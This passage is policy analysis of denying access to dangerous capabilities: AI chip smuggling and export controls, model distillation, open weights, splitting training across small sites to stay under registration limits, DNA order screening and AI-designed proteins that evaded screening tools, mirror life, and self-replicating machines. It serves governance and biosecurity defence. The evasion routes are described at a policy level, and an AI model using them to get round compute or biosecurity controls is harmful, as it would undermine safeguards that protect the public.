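| Huawei Ascend 910B | $49,500 |
| Nvidia H20, sold legally | $82,000 |

The table compares only raw speed, so it understates the H20, which has plenty of memory and runs trained models well. It also doesn't show that Huawei's chips are awkward for developers who have written their software for Nvidia's. Still, smuggled chips and Huawei chips cost about the same, as they would if buyers treated them as substitutes. A developer paying these prices gets between half and two-thirds as much computing power from a fixed budget.

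According to Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, Chinese makers had 41 per cent of the Chinese market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent. Chip controls may have shrunk this market, so these shares do not show how many chips China can produce.

The United States tries to slow this route further up the supply chain by restricting chip-making machines, and the MATCH Act would press its allies to do the same. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories. These machines and factories are easier to control than the chips, because a factory is much harder to smuggle than a chip and very few companies make the machines or own the factories.

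### More efficient training

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. Rahman cites an estimate that training methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips this year would need about 3,300 next year and 1,100 the year after.

Developers denied chips can turn to more efficient methods. Export controls can hardly prevent this, because researchers publish many of these methods and take others with them when they change jobs. But companies with plenty of chips use the methods too, so a blocked developer reaches today's standard only after the leaders have moved past it.

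The length of the delay depends on how fast the whole field is moving. Suppose that the leaders have *k* times as much computing power as a blocked developer, and that their effective computing power, which includes improvements in method, grows by a factor of *g* each year. If the blocked developer grows at the same rate, it is behind by:

Delay in years = log *k* ÷ log *g*

Rahman gives current annual growth factors of 3 for methods, 1.37 for the computing power a dollar buys, and 3.5 for spending on the largest models. Their product, *g*, is about 14.4. Rahman also considers a scenario in which an international agreement slows growth to 1.5, 1.06 and 1.03, making *g* about 1.6.

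| Leaders' advantage in computing power | Delay at current growth | Delay under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 17 months |
| 5 times | 7 months | 3.3 years |
| 10 times | 10 months | 4.7 years |

The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that everyone has the same methods and data. But it explains how a country could be very short of chips and yet only a few months behind. It also suggests that denying chips to one country gains much more time if everyone else slows down too.

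### Copying a stronger model

A developer can save on computing power through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It might ask the stronger model a million mathematics questions, keep the worked solutions, and train its own model to produce similar ones. If each answer is 2,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text) and a million tokens cost $10, all million answers cost $20,000. Discovering how to train a model to reason that well could have cost the original developer millions of dollars.

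OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. The amount of distillation is hard to estimate, because one cannot tell from a finished model how much of its ability came from another model's answers.

Controls on chip exports do little to stop distillation, since the chips that produce the stronger model's answers can be in an American data centre. The model's owner has to stop it by checking who its customers are, limiting how much they can ask, looking for suspicious patterns and hiding the model's full reasoning. This is difficult because many of the questions look like an ordinary customer's. A developer that copies a model this way still needs chips to train and run its own, and a model that only imitates another's answers will usually remain behind it.

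### Downloading an open model

Anyone who cannot train a good model can download one. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify the models. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

People who cannot use a closed model can often wait for a similar open one, which is displacement in time. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without publishing its weights. The next year, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, which by Rahman's figures took nearly twice as much computing to train as GPT-4.

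Such a delay can't be attributed to chip controls, because Meta is an American company and the controls did not limit its supply of chips. Companies also decide how good a model to give away.

The delay for a particular dangerous ability may be longer or shorter than the delay in general performance. The value of a months-long delay depends on what defenders can do in that time.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. The AI Diffusion Rule created an export category for the weights of some AI models, but the US government has since removed it. American export rules also do little to control a model that a Chinese company trains and publishes.

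### Spreading training over many small sites

Developers usually put all the chips for training in one place, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Newer methods allow training across separate sites that exchange much less data. A developer could therefore try to avoid rules on large data centres by using many small ones.

Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modelled whether developers could evade the strictest proposal so far by splitting training across sites. The proposal, an international agreement that Scher and colleagues put forward in 2025, would require the registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. In Rahman's analysis, a developer could stay below that limit at every site and still train AI models that existing or proposed laws cover.

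| Operations used in training | Rule with a threshold at this level | Estimated cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues' proposed ban | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion |

The cost rises much faster than the amount of training. A tenfold increase from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations multiplies the cost by more than 120.

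Judging by the figures for the most expensive case, such a network could not produce models as capable as the current leaders, although Rahman concludes that it could. Small sites use computing power inefficiently, so the model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be only about as good as one that an ordinary data centre could train with 2.1 × 10²⁵. That is roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and about a third of the estimate for GPT-5. Better methods would make the new model better than GPT-4, but leading developers have those methods too.

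The results are also an extrapolation, since the largest published training run of this kind used fewer than 5 × 10²³ operations, about 1/200 of the number in the largest case. Rahman made mostly cautious assumptions about the technology, but generous ones about the supply of data and the time available before anyone noticed.

Rahman proposes that the registration rule count memory as well as speed, since a site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. A group of chips would have to be registered if it exceeded either the computing power of 16 H100s or their combined memory, 1,280 gigabytes. For a model at the 10²⁵ level, this would raise the cost of avoiding registration by about half. Training an equally good model would also take about five times as many sites, so investigators would have more purchases to trace and more employees might talk.

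| Countermeasure | Expected effect on non-state groups | Expected effect on states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are Rahman's judgments, and nobody has tested the measures against a real network. Whistleblower rewards are the closest to becoming law. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people for reporting violations of the chip export rules, though not for reporting secret training.

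### Did the controls fail?

To calculate the displacement share, researchers would have to know how much computing power China would have had without controls, as well as how much was smuggled. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in but the controls blocked the purchase of five million, the controls worked quite well. If they blocked the purchase of only 800,000, smuggling replaced most of what was blocked.

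Epoch AI's figures imply that China acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, and that the world had about 22 million. The table shows what follows if China's share of the world total would have been 10, 20 or 30 per cent without controls.

| China's share without controls | H100-equivalents blocked | Smuggled chips as a share of those blocked | Fall in China's computing power after smuggling |
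|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 million | 66% | 15% |
| 20% | 3.2 million | 21% | 58% |
| 30% | 5.4 million | 12% | 72% |

The same amount of smuggling could mean near failure, as in the first row, or considerable success, as in the third. None of the rows is a forecast. The true figure depends on how much Chinese companies would have spent, and on whether Nvidia could have made more chips for them or would have taken chips from other customers.

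The third column also understates displacement, because smuggling was not the only substitute. Some of the 1.2 million were chips that buyers accepted only because they could not get better ones. Counting just the H20s, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, as displaced purchases raises the share in the middle row from 21 to 26 per cent. Counting Chinese chips and rented ones would raise it further.

The price of smuggled chips is the best evidence that the controls had some effect. Chinese companies would not pay 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, and risk losing the shipment, if they could easily get enough good chips another way. Supporters of nuclear export controls make the same argument about governments that smuggled centrifuge parts.

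Opponents argue that the controls will backfire by speeding up the development of China's chip industry. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy a slower Huawei chip with unfamiliar software. Now it has one, and its purchases help Huawei improve. Tilley would call this adaptation, and it could eventually leave the United States with no chokepoint, as seems to have happened with simple centrifuges.

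This is a serious argument, but it is hard to say how much of the growth the controls caused. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, the Chinese government restricted them. That suggests Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips whatever Washington did, so lifting the controls might not bring back Nvidia's old share of the market.

The disagreement is partly about timing. Suppose controls leave China short of chips for five years but make it independent of foreign suppliers sooner. They could still benefit the United States overall if leadership in AI is settled in those five years. If it is settled later, the controls may leave the United States with a stronger competitor just as they stop working.

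Some of the failures so far reflect problems with enforcement more than with the idea of controlling chips. Mills reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared to be vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist. With that approval, the buyer did not need to find another way to get the chips.

### States and small groups

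A large state can use every workaround. It can build chip factories, tolerate a market in smuggled chips and pay the high cost of inefficient training. But a partial control can still limit the state's use of AI, because the state wants a lot of computing power. With half as many chips, its companies can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, even if they eventually train an equally good model.

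A small group has fewer options but may need much less. It cannot make its own chips, and it would struggle to buy thousands from smugglers or run hundreds of secret sites without being reported. But a group that wants help with a cyberattack does not need to train a leading model. It can download an open one and run it on a few chips that it owns or rents. The November rule would not prevent the renting, because it covers only companies from particular countries and amounts far larger than the group would need. Limits on the number of chips hardly affect such a group, although it may have to wait months for a sufficiently capable open model.

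## Can access to dangerous biology and self-replicating technology be denied?

A published AI model is hard to take back because anyone who has a copy can make more. The same is true of viruses and bacteria, and would be true of a machine that could build copies of itself.

Unlike a smuggled chip, a self-replicating technology can regrow from whatever the authorities fail to destroy. If it doubles in number every day, destroying 90 per cent of it sets it back a little over three days, and destroying 99.9 per cent sets it back only about ten days. The first holder can also give copies away without running out, so one leak can supply people who could never have got past the controls themselves. Controls therefore have to work before the first copy exists, or while a few people still hold all the copies.

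Smallpox is an example of the second case. After the disease was eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed or handed over their samples, and only two secure sites, one in the United States and one in Russia, now keep the virus. But Stewart points out in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that the virus's genome is freely available online, and that in 2017 scientists recreated the closely related horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Nobody can withdraw a published genome, but governments can still try to control the step at which a digital sequence becomes physical DNA.

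### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order DNA online by sending the sequence they want to a company, which makes it and posts it to them. A company that screens its orders uses software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to buy the DNA. The company does not always refuse an order that matches, since vaccine researchers also need parts of dangerous viruses. It can ask for more information, refuse the order or report it.

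*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Washington think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the best chokepoint available against engineered pandemics. Its authors work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening, but they compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where governments could intervene. Restricting the broth that laboratories use to grow bacteria, for example, would achieve little because hobbyists already make their own. Gene-length DNA is much harder to make at home, and only about 200 companies sell it. An order for DNA also reveals more about the buyer's purpose than an order for glassware.

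No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so nobody can measure the screening of DNA orders by the attacks it has prevented. The best evidence comes from researchers who place test orders. IFP reports that several such studies, most of them unpublished for security reasons, found that a determined buyer could obtain hazardous sequences because some suppliers screened badly or not at all.

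### Who has to screen?

| Place | Rules in late 2026 | Share of gene-length suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Compulsory for purchases by federally funded researchers, phased in by October 2027 | 25% |
| European Union | A proposed law would make screening compulsory | 11% |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Not available |
| China | No national rule, but some large suppliers screen voluntarily | 33% |

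The White House issued the American policy on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems. Under the previous framework, from 2024, suppliers simply declared that they screened. A researcher who breaks the new rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

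The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), two bills in Congress would extend the duty to every supplier, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening. Leaders of American DNA companies signed it too. Companies that already screen have to compete with others that avoid the cost.

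Under the British guidance, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The guidance is voluntary, although the government named compulsory screening as a priority in 2025.

The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that suppliers could be fined up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue and that adoption is expected in 2027. Health ministers first debated the Act in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, wants procedures like those for drug ingredients, with licences for the people allowed to receive the most dangerous products.

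Even if the United States and the EU required all their suppliers to screen orders, the laws would apply directly to only 36 per cent of the world's gene-length suppliers. Adding China would bring the figure to 69 per cent. The indirect effect could be larger, because American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the market and foreign companies want to sell to them. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool for this reason. But a company can screen its American orders without screening the rest.

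### How much coverage is enough?

An IFP paper calls for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030. It argues that screening is still useful if one supplier is careless, because a buyer who can't tell which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order. The paper compares this with LoJack, a car tracker hidden so that thieves can't tell which cars have one.

The comparison with LoJack is weaker than it looks, because professional car thieves handled so many cars that they were likely to take one with a tracker eventually, while somebody who needs only one successful order faces that risk much less often. IFP also found in its own modelling that patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and that the benefit rises quickly only after coverage reaches 50 to 60 per cent.

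A simplified version of this model shows why. Suppose a malicious buyer chooses suppliers at random, and a supplier that screens catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders. A buyer who is caught either tries again or stops, by choice or because of the police. If *s* is the chance that an order gets through and *q* is the chance that it is caught and the buyer then stops, the buyer's chance of eventually succeeding is *s*/(*s* + *q*).

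| Suppliers that screen | Chance of success if half of caught orders end the attempts | Chance of success if a tenth do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% |
| 100% | 18% | 53% |

Follow-up after a supplier catches an order matters as much as coverage. In the table, 80 per cent coverage with good follow-up works better than full coverage with poor follow-up. A supplier that refuses an order without telling anyone leaves the buyer free to try another supplier. The new American policy should help, because verified screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

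The figures would be far worse if the buyer knew which suppliers did not screen, since one order would then be enough at any coverage below 100 per cent. IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of companies that screen. This is hard to reconcile with the American policy, because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified. The EU may face the same problem, since *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) suggests a European registry of compliant suppliers so that customers can choose them. A list does less harm if many unlisted companies also screen, and none if the law requires every supplier to screen.

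Estimates of current coverage can also be misleading. An older NTI estimate put the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen voluntarily, at about 80 per cent of the market. IFP's similar target is a share of companies rather than sales. A few large companies can fill most of the world's orders while most small ones don't screen, and a malicious buyer can choose a small one.

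Cost is one reason small suppliers are reluctant to screen customers. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the human check adds 7 to 20 per cent and the AI-assisted one less than 2 per cent. The supplier pays for screening but almost all of the benefit goes to other people, as with hidden car trackers, which is a good argument for making screening compulsory.

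### Machines, fragments and altered designs

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from anyone. Under the new American policy, a machine sold to a federally funded laboratory must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Machines already in laboratories are a bigger problem. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, notes in a Chinese report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), that the policy covers only new machines and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones. Britain's steering-lock rule had the same weakness because it applied only to new cars.

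There are still few of these machines, and they cannot yet make very long sequences. Fitting controls now would be much easier than adding them to thousands of machines later. But IFP knew of nobody in the world who worked on this full-time.

Short DNA fragments pose a separate problem. Up to five times as many companies make them as make gene-length DNA, and the buyer's intent is harder to infer from a short fragment. Each supplier also sees only its own orders. The industry is in the early stages of developing a shared clearing house.

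AI has added a third gap. Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones, but a protein can sometimes keep its function after many of its building blocks change. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins could evade screening in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used a computer to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, then ran these through four screening tools. Thousands got past. Before publishing, the researchers told the tools' developers and worked with them to write patches. The patched tools caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

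The study did not show that the missed designs would have been dangerous, because the researchers never made them and relied on software to predict which would work. IFP reports that when researchers made similarly altered versions of a few harmless proteins, the altered proteins did not reliably keep their function. The patches also seem to still work. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) retested four patched tools on altered sequences cut into fragments. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades.

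Screening software will need new patches for as long as design tools improve. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* reports that Google DeepMind has shown it can add a hidden watermark to AI-designed proteins, which would help suppliers recognise them. The watermark would not help against somebody who used a design tool that doesn't add one.

IFP argued in June 2026 that altered designs were not the most urgent problem, since nobody needs AI to get past a supplier that doesn't screen. By November, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds screening, had become more worried about the technology. They write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new ways of joining short fragments mean gene-length screening is no longer enough by itself, and that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further patches. They remain optimistic,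 but concede that they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well.

Someone turned away by a DNA supplier may also look for a different starting material. Gronvall says there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it, and IFP considers live pathogens a comparably important chokepoint. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on live pathogens, contract laboratories and similar services.

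Making a virus takes skill as well as material. In a trial that Sentinel Bio helped to fund, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models from mid-2025. The AI did not substantially help them complete the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but those who had it did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Screening becomes more important as lack of skill becomes less of an obstacle.

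### Mirror life

Efforts to deny access to mirror life could start before it exists. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, but nobody has made a mirror organism.

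In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in the journal *Science*. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses and other organisms that prey on bacteria. Adamala and colleagues argued that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of natural molecules, might evade many immune defences, infect people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells.

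They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require a large investment. They wanted scientists not to try to create mirror life, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They did not propose to stop all work on mirror molecules, which can make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

Agreement on that general aim has come fairly easily. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. Scientists at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 then discussed the harder question of which earlier steps toward them to restrict. One candidate is building a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins in every cell. A mirror ribosome could produce mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making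 a mirror organism.

Ting Zhu, a chemist at Westlake University in China who builds mirror-image molecular machinery, objected in *Nature* in 2025 to restrictions on the wider field. Zhu argued that a complete mirror organism is far beyond current science, and that the prospect of one should not stop useful work on mirror molecules. Others doubt that a mirror bacterium would survive in the wild, where much of the food has the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues replied that some nutrients have no handedness, so the bacterium might find enough to eat.

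These objections are stronger against some restrictions than others. If mirror bacteria are as distant as Zhu believes, researchers lose very little from a ban on making them. The case against restricting mirror ribosomes is much better, because the benefits might come soon and the danger depends on several further steps. But waiting is also risky, because each published step leaves fewer for a defector to complete alone. AI could also speed up the work, making a 2024 estimate of a decade too long.

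Displacement should be less of a problem with mirror bacteria than with drugs or chips. A chemist who wants longer-lasting medicines can make mirror molecules without making a mirror cell, so the lawful alternative is nearly as good as the forbidden one. Someone who wants to cause a pandemic would have easier options among ordinary pathogens, but those exist with or without a ban on mirror bacteria. The people most likely to defy a ban may be researchers who think the warning about mirror bacteria is wrong.

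### Machines that build themselves

Self-replicating machines are more speculative than mirror life. Nobody has built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw materials, but engineers have discussed how to control one since the 1980s, when the American engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could assemble products molecule by molecule. If such a machine could also copy itself using ordinary matter, it might spread out of control, a scenario known as "grey goo".

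The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded, published guidelines for this technology in 2000 and later revised them. Their central rule is that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The institute suggests making replicators depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. Any replicator that carries its own blueprint should keep it encrypted, so that a copying error makes the blueprint useless instead of producing a mutant.

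If a replicator depended on a special ingredient that it could not make itself, authorities could limit its spread by rationing that ingredient. Suppose the replicator doubles every day and each copy needs one unit of the ingredient. With unlimited supplies, one machine would become about a billion in 30 days. If the only factory made 1,000 units a day, there would be about 21,000 machines after the same period, and closing the factory would stop further growth.

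The new American rule requires benchtop synthesisers to wait for outside authorisation before they make DNA, which is much the same idea as broadcast instructions. Both safeguards work well against accidents and careless users, but less well against a defector who can remove the safeguard or design a machine without it. The same applies to making a mirror bacterium depend on a special nutrient.

Chris Phoenix and Drexler (2004) argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that engineers do not need free-living replicators. A desktop "nanofactory" could make products, including parts for more nanofactories, while fixed in one place and fed with prepared materials. It would not need to move around, use natural resources or evolve. Phoenix and Drexler therefore thought governments could and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator. They also considered grey goo less dangerous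 than new weapons, which would be easier to build and would attract more money.

If Phoenix and Drexler are right about nanofactories, commercial companies would have little reason to break a prohibition on replicators. The prohibition would still need enforcement against people who want a replicator because it spreads, such as a military or a group that wants to do harm, since the nanofactory design offers them nothing.

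Space would make enforcement harder still. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated how a civilisation might spread using probes that land, build copies of themselves and send those onward. In their scenario, the civilisation would take Mercury apart to build solar collectors, then power the launches with six hours of the Sun's output. Probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach about four billion galaxies. The work is theoretical, and Armstrong and Sandberg were mainly interested in why humans see no sign of aliens.

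The probes' speed also affects how hard it would be to recall them. A radio signal sent a year after a probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take 99 years to catch up. The probe and any copies it had made would then have to respond to the signal. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a signal sent too late would never reach the most distant probes. If the probe travelled at half the speed of light, the same signal would catch up in one year, so a recall is possible in principle if the launchers design for it and act quickly.

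### Comparing the three

| | Synthetic DNA | Mirror bacteria | Self-replicating machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | About 200 for gene-length DNA, and up to five times as many for short fragments | None | None |
| Substitutes for legitimate users | Few | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Nanofactories, if anyone can build them |
| Substitutes for an attacker | Live pathogens, or a supplier that doesn't screen | Ordinary pathogens | Other weapons |
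| When denial can start | After the technology has spread | Before the first organism, while some enabling steps remain | Before the first machine, perhaps at the design stage |

Of the three cases, early denial is hardest for synthetic DNA, because thousands of laboratories already depend on it and the genomes of dangerous viruses are public. Screening has to stop a very few orders and let the rest through. But synthetic DNA is also the only case in which researchers can place test orders, find the failures in screening and correct them.

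Funders can refuse to support the creation of mirror life while it still needs a great deal of money and several specialised teams, and they can do so without inspecting thousands of customers. But they can't test whether the refusal works, and they would have to maintain it for decades against a danger nobody has seen. Their influence will also shrink as research on ordinary synthetic cells makes each remaining step cheaper, even if every scientist in the field keeps to the moratorium.

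## How good must denial be if one success is irreversible?

A moratorium on mirror bacteria could hold in every laboratory except one and still fail completely. Few measures against ordinary crime need to be that reliable. Clarke wrote that situational measures "usually ameliorate, not eliminate a problem", which is not enough if a single success would harm everyone permanently. Measures against that kind of harm should be judged by the chance that anybody succeeds at all.

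### The chance of at least one success

If 100 would-be defectors each have a 1 per cent chance of success in a given year, one of them succeeds on average. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent.

Now suppose a government introduces controls that block 90 per cent of attempts. Half of the people they block try a substitute route, which is 40 per cent as likely to succeed as the original. The ten people who get past the controls account for 0.1 expected successes. The 45 who switch have a 0.4 per cent chance each, which adds 0.18. Expected successes fall from 1 to 0.28, or by 72 per cent.

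That would be an excellent result against burglary. But the chance of at least one success is still about 24 per cent. If the same risk recurs every year, the chance of at least one success within ten years is about 94 per cent.

The general formula is:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿᵗ

Here *n* is the number of defectors, *p* is each one's yearly chance of success without controls, and *t* is the number of years. The share of the risk that remains after denial is *r*:

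*r* = (1 − *b*) + *b* × *d* × *e*

In this second formula, *b* is the share of attempts blocked, *d* is the displacement share, and *e* is how well the substitute works compared with the original route.

| Controls | Risk remaining (*r*) | Chance of a success in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Block 90%, half switch | 28% | 24% | 94% |
| Block 99%, half switch | 21% | 19% | 88% |
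| Block 100%, half switch | 20% | 18% | 86% |
| Block 90%, a tenth switch | 14% | 13% | 74% |
| Block 99%, a tenth switch | 5% | 5% | 39% |
| Block 90%, half switch, but only 10 defectors | 28% | 3% | 24% |

Perfecting the controls on the original route helps little if a fairly good substitute is available. Making people less likely to switch helps more, and reducing the number of defectors helps most. To keep the chance of a success below 1 per cent over ten years, the controls would have to remove 99.9 per cent of the original risk. Over a century, they would have to remove 99.99 per cent.

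Hardly any measure against ordinary crime does this well, although a few come close. Clarke (2012) reports in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?* that American mobile phone companies eliminated phone cloning, which had cost up to $800 million a year, by changing their systems. Fraudsters did not turn to the next most common method, getting a phone service with false identity papers. Suicides by domestic gas in England and Wales fell by 99.7 per cent, from 2,637 in 1958 to eight in 1977, but did not stop entirely. In both cases one industry controlled the whole supply.

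The formula assumes that the defectors' chances are independent, which may be wrong. All 100 might rely on the same unproven method. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the method works and gives each defector a 2.8 per cent chance of success a year, and a 90 per cent chance that it can't work at all. Each defector's average chance is still 0.28 per cent a year, but the chance of at least one success is now 9 per cent in the first year and 10 per cent over ten years, instead of 24 and 94 per cent. A first year of failed attempts would also cut the probability that the method works from 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

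A defector who solves one difficult step may also publish the solution and improve everyone's chances at once. And strategic attackers look for the weakest point in the controls, so a substitute that works 40 per cent as well on average may work much better for those who choose it carefully.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument that some technologies would require almost perfect prevention. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

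Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines a world where an atomic bomb needed only a battery, some glass and a piece of metal, instead of scarce uranium or plutonium.

A government that learned of this might close every university physics department. The dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. One might reveal the secret to impress colleagues, or publish it in protest against the closures. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery anyway. The police could confiscate sheets of glass, but broken pieces would still be everywhere.

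The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious problems of coordination between states.
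- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". He defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Prevention must be more reliable when one success can do more damage. Bostrom compares two tasks that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the product is one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a germ that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

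Locks and access controls would not protect against some of Bostrom's other black balls. In one, a new weapon gives a great advantage to whichever state strikes first, so the danger comes from the governments that would be running the controls. In another, ordinary people each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse global warming.

Bostrom finds most familiar measures inadequate against small groups. Punishment does not deter people who accept their own destruction. Restricting materials works only if the materials are scarce when somebody discovers the danger. Censorship may delay the danger, but others can make the same discovery.

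Bostrom estimates that persuading half of the apocalyptic residual to give up would cut the risk from small groups by only 5 to 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether devastation with a new technology will take a thousand attackers, a hundred or only one. Suppose a thousand people are willing and able to attack, and the number needed is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. Losing 500 attackers then prevents devastation only if more than 500 are needed, which has a 10 per cent chance. With a million attackers and six such ranges, the chance is 5 per cent.

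In the earlier calculation, halving the number of defectors cuts the one-year risk from 24 to 13 per cent. The benefit is larger than in Bostrom's scenario because each defector in the calculation will probably fail, whereas Bostrom has in mind a technology that almost anybody could use.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. Hanson had seen no data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking, and worries that people who plan for extreme and unlikely cases will make bad policy. This is a good reply to the claim that the danger is already growing steadily, but it is weaker against Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a single discovery creates the danger and past data would give no warning.

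### How many people are both able and willing?

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, most of whom have no means of causing a global disaster. If 30,000 people had the skills to make a particular pathogen, and they were as likely as anyone else to want to use it, the expected number who were both able and willing would be 0.03. That number would rise to one if a million people had the skills, and to 8,000 if everyone did.

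Skill and motive are probably related, though. The need for years of scientific training may rule out most people who act in a sudden rage, but an organisation with a lasting aim can recruit a scientist or train one. Bostrom points out that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. As far as anyone knows, no such group has ever had a nuclear weapon.

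The starting figures in the calculation, 100 defectors with a 1 per cent chance each, are much too pessimistic for today's technology, because they imply about one success a year without controls and nobody has yet killed a large part of humanity. If there is only one capable defector every ten years, still with a 1 per cent chance, controls that leave 28 per cent of the risk allow about a 3 per cent chance of success in a century. Whether the same controls are nearly adequate or almost useless depends on how many capable defectors there are, which nobody knows.

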